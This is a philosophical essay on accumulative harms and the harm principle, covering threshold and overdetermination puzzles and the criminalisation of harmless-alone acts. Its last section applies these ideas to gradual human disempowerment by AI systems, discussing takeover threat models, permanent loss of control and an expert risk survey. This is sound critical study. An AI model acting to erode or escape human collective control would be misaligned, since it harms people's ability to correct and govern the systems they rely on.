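Kagan denies the third claim. Suppose a single victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, and we ask him at each setting whether he is in pain. He says no when every switch is off and yes when every switch is on. Kagan argues that if no switch changed how he felt, his answer could never change from no to yes. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, even if it is only that he reports mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. If Kagan is right, apparently imperceptible increments are really triggers, perhaps with many small thresholds, and his expected-harm argument covers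 them too.

Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that some cases contain no triggering act, and Spiekermann agrees. He suggests that the victim could say at one setting that he is not in pain, and at the next that it feels just like the previous setting but that he is in pain. Neither report has to be a mistake. People can likewise fail to distinguish each shade in a series from its neighbour and yet see that the first is green and the last is orange. "Feels the same as" is therefore not transitive. The first setting can feel the same as the second, and the second the same as the third, without the first feeling the same as the third.

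If Nefsky and Spiekermann are right, Gibbard's sum does not work for felt pain, because adding up the steps requires every setting to have a definite amount of pain and settings with equal amounts to be interchangeable. Kagan's fallback is that two neighbouring settings might feel identical when the victim compares them directly, but different when he compares each with no current. Spiekermann thinks this concedes the point, since a single switch is then imperceptible in the ordinary sense. Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky exposes serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but does not show that Kagan's conclusion is false.

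Much of this dispute is about pain in particular. Pain matters because of how it feels, so a difference that nobody can feel is hard to count as a harm. But damage to someone's lungs is bad whether or not they notice it, and it can get worse by an amount nobody detects. Kagan therefore has a fairly good case against Nefsky's objection for most kinds of pollution, though he still has to answer Budolfson's.

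Nefsky does not conclude that the torturers do nothing wrong. According to Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Nefsky holds that an act can play a non-superfluous part in bringing about an outcome without making a difference to it. Spiekermann also wants to condemn the torturers, and he does so by revising the first claim. He looks at the smallest groups of acts whose combined effect the victim could feel. If two extra button-presses are noticeable but one is not, each press belongs to many such pairs. On his view, a torturer acts wrongly if the other presses in such a group might or might not happen, because his press might then combine with them to cause more pain.

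It follows that if 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons and cannot undo it, the last one may press his. Parfit would disagree. In his 1988 draft, a torturer's innocent nephew visits on a holiday, when nobody else is working, and gets a turn on the machine. Parfit thinks his one press would be wrong, though many people think it would be harmless. He then supposes that the machine is already halfway up, and asks if it could matter whether the other torturers or a flash of lightning turned it up. The nephew's press has the same effect on the victims in both cases. Parfit thinks this effect is a real though unnoticeable increase in pain, while Spiekermann thinks it is only an increase in voltage.

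### When the harm would happen anyway

By 1988 Parfit had stopped explaining the wrongness of single acts by what groups do together, partly because it is hard to say who belongs to the group. A torturer whose button is disconnected is presumably not one of the people who together hurt the victims, but we know this only by asking what his own act does.

Parfit then had to reconsider the two gunmen, whom he had earlier condemned as members of a pair. He now says that neither gunman harms the victim in the morally relevant sense, because neither shortens the victim's life. They may still be to blame. If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder. If they had agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. If they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, it is harder to say what is wrong, and Parfit falls back on their motives.

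Many polluters are in much the same position, though with better motives. Parfit advises holding back if it requires no sacrifice and there is the slightest chance that enough other people will hold back too. If there is no such chance, making a sacrifice to hold back is pointless. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post in defence of consequentialism, accepts this verdict, since the fault lies with everyone else if they are determined to do the damage whatever I do.

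Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, denies that the gunmen harm their victim even as a pair. He compares them to two reviewers for a journal that rejects an article if either of them advises it to. Both do, and each would have done so whatever the other said. Petersson thinks that to find out whether the pair of rejections made a difference, we should ask what would have happened if the reviewers had not both advised rejection. One of them still would have, and that would have been enough for the journal to reject the article. It is easy to confuse "not both" with "neither" and conclude that the reviewers together harmed the article's author, because he would have been better off if neither had advised rejection.

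If this is right, it counts against the idea that factory owners around an over-polluted lake wrong the fishermen as a group. If the owners had not all discharged their waste, all but one of them probably would have. Petersson's argument assumes that harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A reader who is sure that the two gunmen harm their victim could reject that assumption. Petersson keeps it but does not think the gunmen are innocent. In his view, an act can be wrong, and the agent can share responsibility for the result, because of the process the act starts.

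Barry and Øverland try to determine how strong the reason against such an act is. In their example, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into the water, which makes the lake rise, and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him, and Tom knows that the others will go ahead whatever he does.

A sceptic would say that Tom therefore has no reason to stop. Barry and Øverland do not claim to refute this, but they think it makes one judgement hard to explain. If Robinson could save himself by using force against the 51, it seems that he could impose more on Tom than on an innocent bystander. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not settle whether Tom has a reason to stop, because the answer depends on how we describe what he does. It would be terrible if everyone shovelled waste into the lake, but not if everyone did so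 only when it made no difference.

Some lawyers would count Tom as a cause because his load and 39 others were together enough to flood the island, and those 39 alone would not have been. Barry and Øverland reply with the case of Bill and Ben, who both throw rocks at a window. Bill's rock breaks it, and Ben's then flies through the empty frame. Ben's throw would also have been enough to break the window, so he counts as a cause under the lawyers' test, but he plainly did not help to break it.

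They propose that the strength of the reason against an act depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely the act is to be among those that bring it about. Suppose 51 people, including Tom, tip their waste one after another in an unknown order, and the first 40 loads are enough to drown Robinson. The chance that Tom's load is one of those 40 is 40/51, or about 78 per cent. If 15 loads were enough, the chance would be 15/51, or about 29 per cent.

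They do not equate this with a 78 per cent chance of killing someone who would otherwise live. Tom may tip his waste if that is the only way to save another person from drowning, though he would not be allowed to if Robinson's life depended on him. But he may not tip it just to help a friend tidy her garden, even if 15 loads are enough. If he makes money from tipping the waste, he should share the gains with Robinson's relatives.

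This fits most people's reactions to the case quite well, but it has odd implications. If 4,000 people tipped waste into the lake, Tom's chance of being among the first 40 would fall to 1 per cent, so each person's reason to stop could weaken as more people joined in. Tom's chance of contributing also depends on timing. Barry and Øverland say that if all 51 tip their waste at the same moment and at the same distance from the island, every one of them contributes to the flood. Tom's chance then seems to be 100 per cent, although it makes no difference to Robinson whether the people who kill him act all at once or one after another.

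### Far below, near and far above the threshold

Now suppose Tom knows exactly how many other people will tip waste into the lake, and that it still takes 40 loads to drown Robinson.

| View | 5 others | 39 others | 400 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm (Kagan) | No harm | One death | No harm |
| Membership of a harmful set (Parfit in 1984) | Not wrong, as the set does no harm | Wrong | May be wrong |
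| Harm as making someone worse off (Petersson) | No harm | Tom harms Robinson | No harm, but may be wrong |
| Chance of being among the actual causes (Barry and Øverland) | No reason to stop | As strong as the reason not to kill | Much weaker: 40/401, or about 10 per cent |

Far below the threshold, none of these views gives Tom a reason to stop, which supports Feinberg's assumption that such contributions are harmless. When Tom acts with 39 others, all the views imply that he acts wrongly. The views differ only in the last column, and even there the set view is less strict than it looks, because Parfit limited it to cases in which enough other people act, but not too many.

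Tom will rarely know exactly how many other people will tip their waste. If he thinks every number from 30 to 49 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 20 chance that his own waste will determine whether Robinson lives or dies, which is far too high a risk to take for a tidy garden. If he expects about 400 but cannot be certain, Kagan's formula still gives an expected harm above zero, though it may be so small that almost any benefit outweighs it. Budolfson's objection is strongest here and, for the same reason, when the number Tom expects is far below the threshold.

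When a harm grows by imperceptible increments, there may be no threshold that a contributor could claim to be far from. In Parfit's counterpart to the torturers case, helpers can each pour a pint of water into a cart for a crowd of thirsty, wounded men. Until the cart is full, each pint gives every man the same small amount of extra water, however many pints came before it. After that, any further pint overflows. If pollution works like the cart before it is full, adding to a dirty sky does as much harm as adding to a clean one, and a polluter cannot use the existing damage as an excuse.

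## Whether people may be restricted for acts that are harmless alone

Some contributions to an accumulative harm do nothing, or risk so little that almost any benefit outweighs the risk, and this is the case against restricting them.

1. The state may restrict what a person does only if that act harms or endangers other people.
2. No single contribution to an accumulative harm harms or endangers anyone.
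3. The state therefore may not restrict any contributor.
4. If nobody restricts the contributors, they cause the harm between them.

One could accept all this and tolerate the harm for the sake of liberty, but hardly anyone does when the harm is unbreathable air. Kagan and Shrader-Frechette would deny that single contributions are harmless, Kagan because one of them may push the total over a threshold and Shrader-Frechette because each adds to a risk. Neither answer works when everyone knows that the total is far from any threshold. Most of the legal philosophers discussed below instead question whether the state must restrict only harmful acts.

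### The act and the law against it

Duff and Marshall think writers have conflated two principles under the name "the harm principle". On the harmful-conduct reading, the state has good reason to criminalise an act if it wrongfully harms or endangers others. On the harm-prevention reading, the state has good reason to criminalise an act if doing so would efficiently prevent harm to others, whether or not the act itself is harmful.

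One of their examples is throwing rubbish into a river. If enough people do it, they threaten health, but one person doing it alone does not. The harmful-conduct reading gives the state no reason to stop that person. On the harm-prevention reading, the state can ask whether a rule against dumping would keep the river healthy without placing an unreasonable burden on people, even though one person's rubbish makes no difference.

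In *Harm Principles*, Edwards similarly distinguishes "act-centred" principles, which concern the consequences of the act, from "instrumental" ones, which concern the consequences of the law. If everybody would ignore a ban on tipping, an instrumental principle rules out the ban because it would prevent nothing, whereas on an act-centred principle the ban's uselessness is irrelevant. So the harm-prevention reading is not always the more permissive of the two. Edwards also points out that an act-centred principle can be loosened to cover acts that do harm only when taken together, with pollution as his example.

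Even the loosened version has trouble with the rules that governments make. Duff and Marshall expect a sensible government to set precise rules, because people would disagree about what a general duty to avoid contributing required of them. In their driving example, careless drivers ignore appeals to drive safely, and conscientious drivers are unsure what the appeals require. Detailed advice also fails, because drivers overrate their skill, so the government eventually sets fixed limits.

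A river authority would probably also forbid all dumping. The ban would apply even to a household that dumps only a few vegetable peelings, which we can suppose would do no damage even if every household did the same. The harm-prevention reading can still support the ban if a narrower rule would require an inspector to open every bag.

### Three readings of Mill

Meylan-Stevenson's doctoral thesis on air pollution policy, *Liberty, Harm, and Health* (2025), distinguishes three readings of Mill's principle by what each allows the state to do.

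| Reading | Restrict acts that are harmful in themselves | Restrict contributions to an accumulative harm | Require acts that prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Yes | No | No |
| Contributory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm-prevention | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow reading applies the harmful-conduct reading strictly, but it still allows some restrictions on pollution. Meylan-Stevenson notes that fine particles and benzene are harmful at any concentration, while low levels of nitrogen dioxide become harmful only when they combine with other emissions and cross a safe limit. The state could therefore restrict a car for its particles but not for its small output of nitrogen dioxide.

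The contributory reading comes from Kernohan, who proposed in 1993 that the state may also regulate an individual's activity if it is "part of an accumulative activity which brings about harm to others". This looks like a modest change, since everyone the state restricts still helps cause the harm.

Taken literally, though, Kernohan's formula means that the state loses its permission to enforce a pollution cap once the cap works, because total pollution no longer brings about harm. The state could not act against factory owners who exceed their permits until people began to fall ill. Kernohan could allow the state to regulate activity that *would* bring about harm if nobody regulated it. But then the test would depend on what the regulation prevents, and it would allow nearly the same restrictions as the harm-prevention reading.

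On the harm-prevention reading, the state may also require people to act. Meylan-Stevenson's examples include giving evidence in court and passing an adrenaline injector to someone in allergic shock who cannot reach it. He would also let the state require the owners of large buildings to keep part of their land green, whether or not they had polluted anything. By the same reasoning, the state could require a bank to keep training loan officers even if the bank had automated nothing. Meylan-Stevenson regards such requirements as a last resort, for when the state cannot prevent the harm by restraining those who cause it.

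These readings grew out of a dispute about what Mill meant. In 1972 D. G. Brown argued that Mill allows interference only with conduct that is itself harmful. David Lyons replied in 1979 that interference need only prevent harm, whoever or whatever would have caused it. Brown's reading gives a simple explanation of why Mill leaves people alone when their conduct affects nobody else. It has difficulty explaining why Mill also says society may compel people to testify, to help in the common defence, and to do their fair share of any other "joint work necessary to the interest of the society" that protects them.

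Mill's reason, which he gives later in *On Liberty*, is that everyone who receives society's protection "owes a return for the benefit", and part of that return is a share of the labour and sacrifice of defending society's members from injury. People who have never hurt anyone therefore owe a share too, which Mill says should be "fixed on some equitable principle".

Brown's supporters can answer that, as Mill suggests, people sometimes cause harm by doing nothing. Mark Tunick, who defended Brown's reading in 2024, argues that a witness who refuses to testify may harm the victim by causing distress. Meylan-Stevenson replies that many refusals would distress nobody, especially when the crime is minor, and that courts would still need the evidence.

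Tunick also relies on Mill's objections to the Contagious Diseases Acts of the 1860s, which imposed medical examinations on prostitutes but not on their clients. According to Tunick, Mill objected because it was the clients who directly infected innocent people. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to Tunick, points out that Mill told a Royal Commission in 1870 that if the state examined the women, it should examine the men as well. A rule against interfering with anyone but the direct cause would have ruled out examining the women at all. The paper also cites an 1868 letter in which Mill wanted tougher law against receivers of stolen goods, because without them there could be no professional thieves.

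The paper concedes that none of this proves Lyons was right, because receivers and prostitutes are still part of the causal chain that leads to the harm. The remark about fair shares is better evidence for Lyons, since it applies to people outside that chain. But a reader who thinks Mill was wrong to demand so much could still adopt the contributory reading, which is enough to justify most restrictions on pollution.

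### Fair imputation

A judge might agree that a rule against dumping rubbish prevents disease, and still object to convicting someone whose own bag harmed no one. The legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch gave this objection its best-known form in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996). He calls a harm "remote" when something else, such as another person's decision, has to happen between the act and the harm. He wants the state to show that the eventual harm can fairly be imputed to the person who acted before it criminalises the act.

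Von Hirsch and Andrew Simester developed the idea in their book *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, Ferzan's 2013 review of the book, reports that their main test is "normative involvement" in what the other person does. Someone who urges a crime, advises on how to commit it or supplies a military flamethrower is involved, but someone who merely does something that others may imitate is not. Simester and von Hirsch want to respect people as separate agents, each responsible for their own choices.

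Passive begging is a good test case for whether people may be restricted for acts that are harmless alone. According to the "broken windows" theory of crime, beggars signal to criminals that nobody is policing the area. Baker's *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms* examines laws based on this theory, which criminalize conduct that would be harmless if it did not encourage others to offend. Andrew Cornford's *Indirect Crimes* raises a related concern, that such laws can make our freedom to do valuable things depend on whether other people meet their moral obligations.

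A household that tips its rubbish into the river has not urged its neighbours to do the same, so it too seems to pass the test. But Duff and Marshall point out two ways in which accumulative harm is different. The neighbours' tipping does not depend on what this household does, and if the river becomes dangerous, the household has contributed to the danger directly, however slightly, whereas a beggar contributes to a burglary only through the burglar's decision. Cornford's concern is also weaker here. A driver whose city limits traffic loses some freedom because there are many other drivers, who need not have done anything wrong.

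Duff and Marshall don't think this small contribution justifies convicting everyone who breaks the rule. They argue that the wrong lies in breaking the rule itself. The state first makes a regulation that prevents harm efficiently and places no unreasonable burden on anyone. Making the regulation condemns nobody, so the state need not show that tipping was already wrong. Once a good regulation is in force, citizens have a duty to one another to obey it, and breaking it is a public wrong that the state has a reason to criminalise. The argument is not circular, because the wrong comes from the regulation rather than from the criminal penalty.

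They admit that the state cannot tell a driver who could safely exceed the speed limit that he must obey it in order to drive safely. The state has to tell him that he must obey because it needs a strict rule to make other people drive safely. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner have objected that punishing one person to prevent harm by others treats her as a mere means. Edwards replies that the state does not do this if it also refuses to punish anyone who has done no wrong or does not deserve it. That reply holds only if breaking the rule really is wrong.

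Ferzan doubts that restricting people for acts that are harmless alone is always justified. She asks why Mario Andretti, a champion racing driver, must keep to 55 miles an hour, and finds Simester and von Hirsch's answers inadequate. They say that legislatures cannot draft a law that catches only the dangerous drivers. She replies that courts might still excuse a driver who can prove he was safe. They say that people who exempt themselves are selfish. She objects that this assumes the law ought to apply to them, which is the point in dispute. They also say that other drivers rely on everyone obeying the limit. Ferzan accepts that this can make speeding dangerous on a busy road, but argues that the state should then punish the danger. She concludes that even if a law is the best a legislature can do, punishing a person whom everyone knows to be harmless may still be unjustified.

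I think her objection is convincing about the household with the peelings. Like Andretti's conduct, the household's would be safe even if everybody else did exactly the same.

The argument is much less convincing when applied to a household that keeps tipping ordinary rubbish after its neighbours have started taking theirs to the dump. That household's tipping is also harmless, but only because the neighbours take the trouble to obey.

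H. L. A. Hart's principle of fair play explains why the household acts wrongly. Hart held that when people restrict their own liberty in a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. The household enjoys the clean river but leaves the restraint to others, so it wrongs them even if nobody falls ill. Ferzan's point about proportion still applies, because the household has cheated its neighbours but has not poisoned them. Duff and Marshall likewise say that a court should sentence for the breach alone unless the prosecution proves actual danger.

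Robert Nozick thought that Hart's principle would let people impose debts on others by giving them benefits they hadn't requested. Suppose your neighbours run a public radio channel, each taking a day, and you sometimes enjoy listening. Nozick denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes. Meylan-Stevenson answers with George Klosko's distinction between goods that people need for an acceptable life and goods that are merely pleasant to have. On this view, clean water can create an obligation that a radio channel cannot. The distinction also limits what counts as Mill's "joint work", which might otherwise include mowing the neighbours' lawns.

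### Interests instead of rights

Even if breaking a good rule is wrong, the state still has to show that the rule is good. The obvious reason for a rule against tipping is that people downstream have a right to clean water. Kernohan denies that rights can justify a rule when the harm is both public and accumulative, and the main theories of rights do struggle to justify one.

On Hart's will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. A farmer downstream from a single factory could insist that it stop polluting, or release it from its duty in return for payment. If a whole town drinks the water, he cannot release the factory on his own, because the same discharge reaches everyone. On an interest theory such as Joseph Raz's, a person has a right when one of their interests is weighty enough to put someone else under a duty. Everyone has a weighty interest in clean water,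 but one household's pollution hardly affects that interest, so it is difficult to derive the household's duty from it.

A defender of rights could say that the townspeople hold their right against the government, which owes them protection. This is plausible, but it is close to Kernohan's conclusion, because each household's duty then depends on the scheme the government adopts, and the government still has to design that scheme around people's interests.

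*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* attributes a similar view to Mill, in which violating someone's rights is only one way to harm them. Candidates who lose a fair competition are also harmed, but society allows this because competition serves the general interest. This broad view of harm makes it easier to count the effects of pollution as harm, but it also makes harm very common, so a state that may act to prevent any harm would have grounds to intervene in a great many activities.

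### Whether the principle still restrains anything

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999) that the principle no longer settled disputes, because people who once condemned conduct as immoral had learned to call it harmful, and now every side alleged harm. Ferzan thinks the fear of future harm has since stretched the principle to "the breaking point", because so many acts might lead to somebody causing harm.

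The harm-prevention reading is especially vulnerable to this objection. Edwards discusses an example from Hamish Stewart in which people are so traumatised by the thought of others drinking carrot juice that they cannot get on with their lives. Banning carrot juice might prevent real harm, and banning daisy-picking might too, because it would spare some people back injuries and allergic reactions.

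Meylan-Stevenson replies that the principle still excludes coercion on purely religious, moralistic or paternalistic grounds, and that the state must also weigh costs and benefits. The exclusion is worth having, but it does not answer Harcourt's complaint that moralists can restate their case in terms of harm.

In *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory* (2014), von Hirsch says Harcourt overlooks that one could add a requirement of fair imputation. This requirement would protect the beggar. It does less to restrain regulation if Duff and Marshall are right that breaking a good rule is itself a wrong, because the government can then make an act wrong by making a good rule against it. Their argument shows why people should obey good rules, so a legislature cannot also use it to decide which rules are good.

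Edwards has a more promising answer. Criminal law itself does harm, because it damages prisoners' families and careers, deters people from innocent activities that are close to an offence, and sometimes punishes the wrong person. A legislature should therefore compare the harm a ban would prevent with the harm it would do, and with what other measures could achieve. A ban on picking daisies would clearly fail this test. But the comparison requires judgement, and two legislatures could accept the same principle and reach different results. Harcourt is right that the principle alone gives no way to weigh one harm against another, so most of the restraint on legislatures has to come from further limits.

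### Limits on the state

Requiring the combined harm to be serious rules out restrictions in the daisies case, but not in the carrot juice case if the trauma is deep and widespread. To rule them out there too, the state has to disregard distress that people feel only because they disapprove of what others do. Otherwise the majority could ban whatever it hated enough. The harm should also be likely, so "What if everyone did that?" is a reason for regulation only when enough people are doing it or probably will. A town would suffer if everyone became a dentist, but it doesn't need to limit the number of dentists, because people have good reasons to take up other work.

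Mill's demand for equitable shares protects people from carrying more than their part of the burden. That demand is hardest to meet for people whose conduct would be safe without any rule. Duff and Marshall consider letting expert drivers take a test that would exempt them from some limits. They point out that if the public paid for the tests, it would be subsidising a privilege, and if the drivers paid, the rich could buy their way out. Tolerating a small unfairness to the expert may be better than either arrangement. Meylan-Stevenson adds that fairness normally favours restraining those who cause a harm before demanding work from those who do not. He thinks companies have less reason to complain than individuals, since a company has no life of its own to live, though he acknowledges that its staff and customers may end up bearing the burden.

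Some writers would require the state to use the least restrictive means that achieves its goal. Meylan-Stevenson thinks this is too strict, because a slightly more intrusive measure might prevent far more harm. He compares a ban on smoking in indoor public places, which seems proportionate, with a ban on all tobacco sales, which might protect more people from second-hand smoke but would be much more intrusive.

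When a harm has a threshold, a measure can also be too weak. Suppose that 300 households each tip one bag of rubbish a week into a river that can safely take 60 bags. A campaign that persuades 200 of them to stop inconveniences those households but leaves the river unsafe. If a free collection service would bring the number of bags down to 50, the state does not need a ban. Otherwise it may have to go further, because the efforts of the households that stopped would be wasted.

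The last limit requires the state to try a licence, a tax or a civil penalty before criminal punishment. This fits Duff and Marshall's account, in which regulation comes first and criminal law is a possible response to breaches. Germany has a separate category of regulatory offences, which the state can penalise without treating the offender as a criminal. Duff and Marshall are wary of relying on such a category too readily. They think a breach of a fair rule deserves public censure, and they would rather have a criminal law that deals sensibly with minor wrongs. Simester and von Hirsch also reject the idea that criminal law is always a last resort, because they think some acts call for condemnation.

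That is true of murder, but it is hard to believe of a factory that discharges six tonnes on a five-tonne permit while the lake stays safe. A civil penalty larger than the savings from cheating would protect the scheme without making the owner a criminal. Deliberate deception is a better candidate for criminal law. Volkswagen was criminally convicted for cheating on vehicle emissions tests, and prosecutors did not have to show that any particular car had made anyone ill.

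## Whether losing collective control is a harm to others

The case for restricting contributors assumes that their acts together do serious harm. This is clear for a poisoned lake but much less obvious for a society that has handed most of its decisions to AI systems, because its members might be richer and better served than before. Mass delegation is a harm in Feinberg's sense only if it sets back people's interests and wrongs them. We also need some reason to think that it would make people lose control.

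### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by claiming that economies, cultures and states today give people much of what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also need human work and cooperation to run, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. The paper treats this dependence as the more important reason, and as easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

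In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, which gives firms a reason to make those things. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, people would lose their wages and firms would have less reason to produce for ordinary households. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Even before AI can do a job, a student has little reason to spend ten years training for it if AI may take it over. Fewer people can then do the job, so employers need AI more.

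Earlier machines also replaced workers, who mostly moved to tasks the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do the new tasks too.

Their argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs compete for people's attention, and until now they could spread only through people. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear along with their communities. This safeguard was always crude, and it weakens if AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what a society produces, because a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers.

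A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who depend on skilled workers and willing recruits have a reason to build schools and grant political rights, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The paper compares a future automated state to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and so need less from their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with AI systems could hold elections as before and still have little reason to care about the voters.

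The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. Strong institutions can evidently survive the loss of one incentive. However, Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its ministries and army, so we can't infer from Norway what would happen if a state stopped needing its people for any of these things.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that problems in the economy, the state or culture can spread to the others, even though a healthy state might correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture a bad state. For example, the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape law and public opinion. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, the payments replace lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their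 earnings. The payments are safe only as long as the government remains responsive to them for some other reason.

Managers and ministers can bring this about just by continuing to make choices that look sensible from their own positions, without a hostile AI system or a plot. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure land, energy or food, and may die out. It explains why the pressures would all push in one direction but doesn't estimate how strong they are.

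### When the loss is permanent

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor temporary delegation is enough. People can keep their influence without supervising every action, provided that they can still challenge decisions, change the objectives and revise the arrangements.

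The paper separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The first, H, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much effective influence people have at a given time. The second, Q, is the probability that they will keep or regain their influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. So

probability of permanent loss = 1 − Q.

The number of decisions a country has automated is a poor guide to its risk of permanently losing control. A country that has automated every ministry might score only 0.1 on H, its people's current influence. If it still trains officials, and parliament can order the systems off and be obeyed, its Q might be 0.95, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of permanent loss. A neighbour that has automated less might score 0.6 on H but have closed its training colleges and signed contracts it cannot end. If its Q is 0.7, its chance of permanent loss is 30 per cent. These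 numbers are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure H or Q.

It is also hard to prove that a loss is permanent. A society that has failed to recover control for thirty years might still recover it later. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for evidence of why recovery is impossible, not just evidence that it has not happened yet.

Feinberg's definition of harm doesn't require permanence. A broken leg is a harm even though it heals, and twenty years without collective control could be a very serious one. Permanence still matters, because it makes the loss much larger and means a government can't safely wait to see how things turn out before it acts.

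### Resistance, and AI that helps people

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that speeds the process but ignore feedback that would slow it, such as people's resistance. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 with demands that included limits on AI. Many workers displaced by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Countries also differ. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects many different paths, some with reversals and some with serious conflict.

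This is a strong objection to the claim that the loss would be global and permanent. If even one large country kept competent officials and working elections, others could learn from it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that held back might become poorer and weaker than those that did not, and that AI could help governments stop protests before they grew. History doesn't settle the matter, since Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. The objection gives more reason to doubt that control would be lost smoothly and unnoticed than to think that the people who resist would win.

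Other critics could say that AI might give people more control than they have ever had. Their best evidence is that most people have little control now. Few voters can make sense of a finance bill, many claimants who could appeal against a refusal never do, and ministers rely on officials whose work they can't check. An AI system that worked faithfully for a citizen could explain the bill, draft the appeal and compare what a ministry promised with what it spent. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, and their proposed remedies include AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

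*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the view that artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI powerful enough to dominate humanity, would not disempower humanity if its final goals matched human goals, because doing so would defeat those goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also points out that one party can gain control without another losing it, so a government and its citizens might both gain.

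"Human goals" are always the goals of particular people. According to *Misalignment or misuse?*, the people who controlled an obedient AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. Several parties can also lose control together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many firms at once. Obedient systems can also produce a result that nobody wanted. For example, each bank's AI might pursue that bank's profits as instructed while lending as a whole moved beyond anyone's control.

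Relying on an AI delegate also means handing over decisions. If a citizen can't tell whether her delegate argues well, she has given up one more decision, however loyal the delegate is. The optimists are right that AI can strengthen collective control, but only where people can still judge its work and replace it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that relying on courts and constitutions to protect people, whatever AI systems are like, moves the problem to whoever controls the AI or enforces the rules. Institutions can protect a weak party by ensuring that a strong one would lose a lot in a conflict, but this works only while the loss is large compared with what the AI can produce. Every constitution has depended on its enforcers, but enforcement has usually required many people, so no small group could ignore the law alone. Automated enforcement would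 remove that safeguard.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about likelihood. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

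The panel considered 24 risks, and each member estimated severity only for risks within their own expertise. For "loss of human agency and autonomy", 127 members reported expertise. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to what they expected over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists democratic norms among the ten areas of harm the panel considered.

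Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity. Even with precautions in place, though, the panel's average estimate of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was between 5 and 10 per cent. The panel gave higher estimates for a related risk, the centralisation of power, averaging 18 per cent without new precautions and 11 per cent with them.

These figures are hard to interpret because the category is so broad. It covers delegating key decisions to AI, but also people feeling disempowered or becoming "cognitively enfeebled". One expert had gradual disempowerment in mind and put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, or 5 per cent with precautions. Another pointed to suicides linked to reliance on AI for emotional support, a real harm but one that has little to do with collective control.

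Saeri and colleagues also warn that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and have no record of accurate forecasting. The panel may also have underestimated slow social changes, because a cyberattack that costs $100 billion is easier to picture than an equally serious gradual change. Five years is a short time for a gradual process. One panel member expected the loss of agency to be neglected during those years, and thought they might be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes. The study is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel how likely people are to lose control permanently.

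### Which interest suffers

If losing collective control leaves people unable to afford food, their welfare interests have suffered on any account. The difficult case is relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably under institutions they can't change.

Feinberg's list of welfare interests does not include a share in government, so a comfortable person might lose that share and keep everything on the list. But she has lost security, because she now depends on institutions that nobody could correct if they began to treat her badly. If an insurer secretly cancels the fire policy on your house, you are worse off from that day, even if the house never burns down. How much worse depends on the risk of fire. Similarly, the setback to her welfare depends on how likely the institutions are to treat her badly, which Kulveit's critics dispute.

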